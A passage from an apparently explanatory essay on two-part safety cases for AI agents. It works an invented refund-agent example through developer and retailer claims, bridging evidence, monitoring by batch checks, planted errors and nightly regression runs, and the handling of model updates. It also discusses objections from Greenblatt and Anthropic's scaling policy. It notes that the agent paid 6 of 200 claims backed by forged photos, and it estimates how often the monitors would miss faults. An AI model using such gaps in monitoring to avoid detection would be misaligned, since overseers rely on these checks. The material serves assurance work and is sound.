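| Separate safety and confidence arguments | Yes | Yes, as context | Yes, in its own argument | Only within the top claim | No |
| Operational claim points | Yes | Yes, including who maintains them | Yes, in its own argument | Only within the top claim | The operator |
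| Assurance 2.0 | Yes | Yes, often as side-claims | Yes, from four perspectives | Only within the top claim | No |
| Kane's argument | Yes, as the meaning of a score | Yes, as assumptions | Partly, in the validity argument | Yes | Partly, through the decision |
| Safety element out of context | Yes | Yes, for the integrator to confirm | Partly, through required rigour | Assumed by the supplier | The integrator |
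| Context of use | Yes | Yes | Mixed into "credibility" | Yes | The company and the regulator |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes | Where someone has reported them | No, only gaps in reporting | The benchmark's purpose | No, only two types of reader |

The methods that treat confidence most thoroughly cover purpose and the relying party least. They were mostly designed with a system that has one main use in mind, such as a pump or an aircraft, where the top claim could include the purpose and everybody knew who would depend on the system. A general-purpose model has no single use to put in the top claim.

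The car industry and the FDA handle this better because they give part of the work to whoever wants to use the component or model. A supplier doesn't have to guess a car maker's design, and the FDA doesn't expect a model to be credible for every question about every drug. AI developers and deployers could divide the work the same way, with each still using side-claims, defeaters and confidence arguments for its own part. The developer would be responsible for its measurements and the conditions they depend on, and the deployer for its purpose, its checks and the losses it is willing to risk.

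## A safety case in two parts, worked through an example

England's health service has divided safety cases between suppliers and users since 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that the maker of a health IT product writes one case and can reuse it for every customer. Each hospital must then write its own case about the risks of using the product there.

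The refund agent could have a safety case with the same structure. The example below uses invented details and combines methods that engineers and regulators already use, mainly separate safety and confidence arguments, the car industry's lists of assumptions, and the FDA's context of use.

### The developer's part

The developer's top-level claim is:

> Refund agent 3.1, with the model, instructions, tools and payment block listed here, makes a wrong payment on no more than 0.3% of requests like those in the test set. The 0.3% is a 95% upper confidence limit, based on 1,000 test requests with no wrong payments.

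The rest of the developer's part fills in the details.

| Item | Developer's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent 3.1, a named model version, fixed instructions, and tools for reading messages, looking up orders, and paying or declining refunds |
| Safeguard | Ordinary code that blocks any refund above the purchase price |
| Test requests | 1,000 real requests from different customers, chosen at random from a year of records at 12 online clothing shops |
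| Grading | Two people reviewed every decision. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong person, is for the wrong amount or breaks the shop's refund policy |
| Result | No wrong payments; 22 honest customers refused |
| Known failures | In a separate test, the agent paid 6 of 200 claims that used forged photos of damaged goods |
| What the user must do | Keep the order database current, and let refused customers appeal to a person |
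| What ends the claim | A new model version; any change to the instructions, tools or payment block; a newly discovered kind of failure; or the passing of 12 months |

The developer gives readers what they need to challenge the 0.3%. For example, if the test requests had been variations on a few templates, the developer would have to disclose that in the entry for test requests. The developer doesn't call the agent safe or recommend a use for it. A retailer with 2,000 requests a day should expect the agent to refuse about 44 honest customers a day, and needs somebody to handle their appeals.

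The last entry resembles a list in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which calls for new tests after a change of model or provider, a change to new prompt templates or document-ranking methods, or a major change to the documents a system uses.

### The retailer's part

The retailer, or somebody working for it, writes the other half. Its top-level claim is:

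> The retailer is justified in letting refund agent 3.1 pay customers' refunds without an employee approving each one. A wrong payment costs the retailer £40 and a check costs £1, so skipping the checks saves money if fewer than 2.5% of payments are wrong, and the retailer has good evidence that the rate is lower. This claim lapses on 30 June, or earlier if the developer's claim ends first.

Feakins and colleagues explain that in established safety practice a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In this example, the risk owner could be the retailer's finance director, who would sign the claim.

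Four bridging claims connect the developer's result to the retailer's conclusion. Each comes with a defeater and the retailer's answer to it.

| Bridging claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests resemble the test requests | The agent processed 300 of the retailer's own requests in the background, with no wrong payment | Shoppers may write different requests once they learn that nobody reads them | Staff check a sample of payments every day |
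| Failures are not strongly correlated | The 300 requests came from a whole month, with no cluster of errors | A faulty update could make every payment wrong at once | The software releases payments in batches of 500, after an employee has checked ten |
| Staff notice errors and reverse them | Staff caught 40 of 50 wrong payments that a manager had planted | Staff may stop looking closely after months without an error | The manager plants five more each month and records how many they catch |
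| The version is unchanged | The developer has agreed to announce updates, and every payment record includes the version | The model's provider may change the model without changing its name | The software runs 100 fixed requests every night and reports any changed decision |

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists five ways to deal with a challenge to a safety argument: rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence, relying on a procedure that the operator follows, or monitoring for the problem. The retailer changes the system to deal with the faulty update, adds a procedure to deal with inattentive staff, and monitors for the other two problems.

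With four batches a day, an employee makes 40 checks for £40, whereas checking every payment would cost £2,000. If an update made every payment wrong, the employee would almost certainly notice before any money went out. A fault in one payment in ten is harder to spot. An employee who catches 80% of the errors they see would miss the fault in a given batch 43% of the time, but would miss it in all four batches on only about 4% of days.

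The same checks also address the doubt about shoppers changing their behaviour. Staff see 280 payments a week, so if the error rate rose to 2.5%, they would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one error within a week.

Some bridging claims matter more than others. The retailer's own 300 clean requests rule out an error rate above about 1%, which is below 2.5%, so the retailer could reach its conclusion without the developer's figure. It still needs the developer's list of known failures and the events that end the claim, because it would struggle to discover those itself. It also needs staff to notice errors, because the daily checks would otherwise be useless, but it doesn't need to reverse those errors, since the £40 is calculated as if it gets nothing back.

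### The same steps for the bank

The bank fills in the same form. It wants to let the agent make transfers unattended and, given its costs, this requires a failure rate below 0.025%.

The bank's case fails at the claim that real requests resemble the test requests. The developer tested refund requests from clothing shoppers, and the bank has no evidence that instructions to move savings are similar. The developer's claim doesn't even cover the bank's system, because the claim stops applying if the tools change, and the bank would replace the refund tool with a transfer tool. The payment block would also be useless, because a transfer has no purchase price to check the payment against.

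Even if the bank ignored all this and assumed that its requests were similar enough, its safety case would still fail, because 0.3% is 12 times the rate it can accept. The forged photos are another bad sign, because thieves who attack a bank can make much more money than people who lie about a damaged shirt, so they will probably try harder and more often.

None of this shows that the agent is bad at transfers. The bank could still make the narrower claim that it is justified in letting the agent prepare transfers for an employee to approve. The developer only had to describe its tests and conditions precisely enough for the bank to see that they didn't apply.

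### After a model update

Suppose the developer moves the agent to a newer model and calls the result version 3.2. Both top-level claims lapse, but much of the work behind them is still good.

| | Still usable | To redo |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's part | Definition of a wrong payment, grading method, source of test requests | Description of the system, tests, limit, known failures |
| Retailer's part | Purpose, loss and check costs, batches, appeals process | The run on its own requests, the planted errors if the new agent fails in different ways, the nightly comparison, the end date |

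The developer should test the new version on both old and new requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends keeping a fixed set of tests for comparing versions and adding a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. Its measure of change is

*D* = the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

where an outcome is something like paying, declining or passing the case to a person. Suppose the two versions of the refund agent differ on 18 of the original 1,000 requests, so *D* is 1.8%. On inspection, version 3.2 pays 12 honest customers whom version 3.1 refused, and refuses six whom version 3.1 paid. Wrongful refusals have fallen from 22 to 16, so the average has improved, but six people who would have got their money now won't.

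*D* doesn't change if the new version pays the right customer the wrong amount, because the outcome is still "pay". *RADE* therefore pairs *D* with a check of correctness. Language models can also give different answers to the same request on different days, so the developer should run the old version twice and see how often its outcomes differ before attributing all 18 differences to the update.

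The new limit should come from fresh requests, because the developer may have adjusted the agent until it passed the old ones. If version 3.2 makes one wrong payment in 1,000 fresh requests, the 95% limit rises from 0.3% to 0.47%, still far below the retailer's 2.5%.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that an organisation should suspend an agent as soon as its model changes, discard the old baseline and reinstate the agent only after it passes new tests. Hawkins would also allow temporary restrictions. The retailer can go back to approving every payment until it has 300 clean cases with the new version, which takes about four hours and costs £300.

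For the bank, the same precaution would mean approving 12,000 transfers at a cost of £60,000. It could avoid frequent updates by staying on an old version, but not indefinitely, because providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). A user with strict requirements therefore has to pay for its evidence repeatedly, and should include that cost when deciding whether the agent is worth using.

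Some updates arrive unannounced. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, so their owners can't freeze the system they assessed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite faults at Anthropic in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to the interface. They propose that deployers write down what they require of a model, test each type of risk separately and block any update that falls short. In their own small trial of 25 programming prompts, results changed much more between Claude versions on tasks that required a strict data format than on tasks such as authentication. A database function from one model passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect a silent update, but with three to five runs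 per prompt it could have been chance.

The nightly run of 100 requests has the same weakness. It would quickly reveal a large change, but on about 90% of nights it would miss a new fault that affects one request in 1,000.

### Responsibility and small deployers

A developer could use the split to shift blame onto its customers. It might run a few tests, attach 20 conditions and attribute every loss to a retailer's failure to meet one of them.

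The NHS rules provide a partial answer. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that a maker must give its safety case to the hospital and identify any risk controls it has transferred there. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, a maker can keep its risk file private and disclose only the remaining risks. A retailer with the same rights as a hospital could read a condition such as "an employee must review every payment" before buying, and see that the agent was unsuitable for unattended refunds. The developer would also remain responsible for its own claims and for any known failure it left out. A retailer with no other supplier may still have to accept whatever conditions it gets.

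Many deployers may never write their part, which is the more serious practical problem. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and got replies from 204. Of the technologies with usable data, 17.3% had both the maker's and the hospital's safety case, and 70.1% had neither. Some organisations hadn't asked suppliers for their cases. Others thought the rules covered only a few core systems, or reviewed old systems only after a serious incident. The figures come from the organisations' own records and measure missing documents, not harm to patients. Hospitals have trained clinical safety officers, so a toy shop, which has no such staff, may be even less likely to write its part.

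The best reply is that the amount of work should depend on the stakes. NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* proposes that one line of justification be enough for risks that are already low. The toy shop could fit its part on a page, listing the cost of a wrong refund, the cost of a check and the result of running the agent on 120 past requests. The software firm that sells the agent could supply a form for the shop to fill in.

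Organisations may use a ready-made form without adapting it to local conditions, as Oskrochi and colleagues mention some have done with another organisation's safety case. The short version also works only because refunds are cheap. A small care home that wants an AI system to manage medicines can't justify that with 120 clean cases, and it may have nobody who can do more. The objection remains for deployers like that, and they should probably not use such a system unattended until someone with the necessary skills has assessed it.

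### Hazards that every user shares

Some hazards depend little on who the customer is. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it makes no sense for each of 10,000 shops to assess that risk separately, because none of them can fix the model and the likely victims aren't their customers.

This objection is correct, and it limits what the two-part case is for. The developer should address shared hazards in a full safety case of its own, which should justify how much risk is acceptable and which no deployer should be able to waive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something similar for the whole industry. Under this recommendation, once models can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, their developers should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly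 more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them.

Losses can also be tolerable for each user but large in total. Suppose 10,000 small shops use the refund agent, each pays 20 refunds a day, and a faulty update makes every payment wrong for a day. Each shop loses £800, which its own part of the case might reasonably treat as tolerable, but together they lose £8 million. Only the developer or a regulator can see the total, so the developer's part should also explain how it limits such failures, for example by giving an update to 1% of shops first.

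### Paperwork in place of safety work

In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review of the Nimrod crash, said that the aircraft's outsourced safety case had produced a lot of paperwork describing it as safe but had missed obvious risks. He called this "paper safety". Length makes the problem worse. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to the Hazards Forum, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

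Hawkins replies that the fault lies in how people write safety cases. The Nimrod review itself concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Hawkins wants authors to look for challenges at every step, while they can still change the design, instead of defending a finished product. A reader can then ask what the case changed. If it changed nothing, its authors may not have looked very hard for problems. In the refund example, the doubt about faulty updates led the retailer to release payments in batches.

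That is a sensible test, but Hawkins illustrates the method only with a simplified infusion pump, and there is little evidence from practice. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) is based on 19 interviews, and the earlier surveys it lists include ones with 10, 31 and 52 participants. These studies cover how people use and assess such cases, so they can't show whether the cases prevent accidents. All 11 of the NHS focus groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but many of the participants do this work for a living. The objection is therefore unresolved. Splitting the case should at least make each part shorter, and the people who run the refund desk only have to read their own part.

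### Whether companies will write rigorous cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases will do much to control the most dangerous systems. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt expects that companies won't make serious cases that hold up for the worst risks, and that a company that failed to make one very likely wouldn't stop. Its researchers would be under pressure to make the company look good, and having to argue that a model is safe would distort their thinking. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides and is reviewed by outside experts.

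Greenblatt also considers the reply that the burden of proof should be on the developer, because when evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, it is better to conclude that they can't show a system is safe than that nobody has shown it's dangerous. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws wouldn't be enough to trigger strong action. Developers should still admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and might include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

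Feakins and colleagues answer part of this. They think Greenblatt's complaint about distorted thinking applies to cases that merely confirm a decision, whereas a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They may be right about a company that wants to find out whether its model is safe, but their answer doesn't explain why a company in a race would stop if it found it couldn't show that its model was safe.

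Anthropic's policy supports Greenblatt on that point. The company used to commit to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any of its existing protections.

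A two-part case would help a little, because it requires less of the developer. A company that can't show its model is safe can still publish accurate test results, conditions and known failures, which is close to the risk report Greenblatt wants. Outside review could reduce the pressure to make the results look good. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

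For refunds, competition may even improve the developer's part, since a retailer that loses money can switch to a supplier with better evidence. Competition is much less likely to help with catastrophic risks, because most of the people who would be harmed aren't customers and can't switch. Greenblatt's objection therefore stands for those risks unless the same requirements bind every leading developer. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its policy, where it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether their arguments are good enough.
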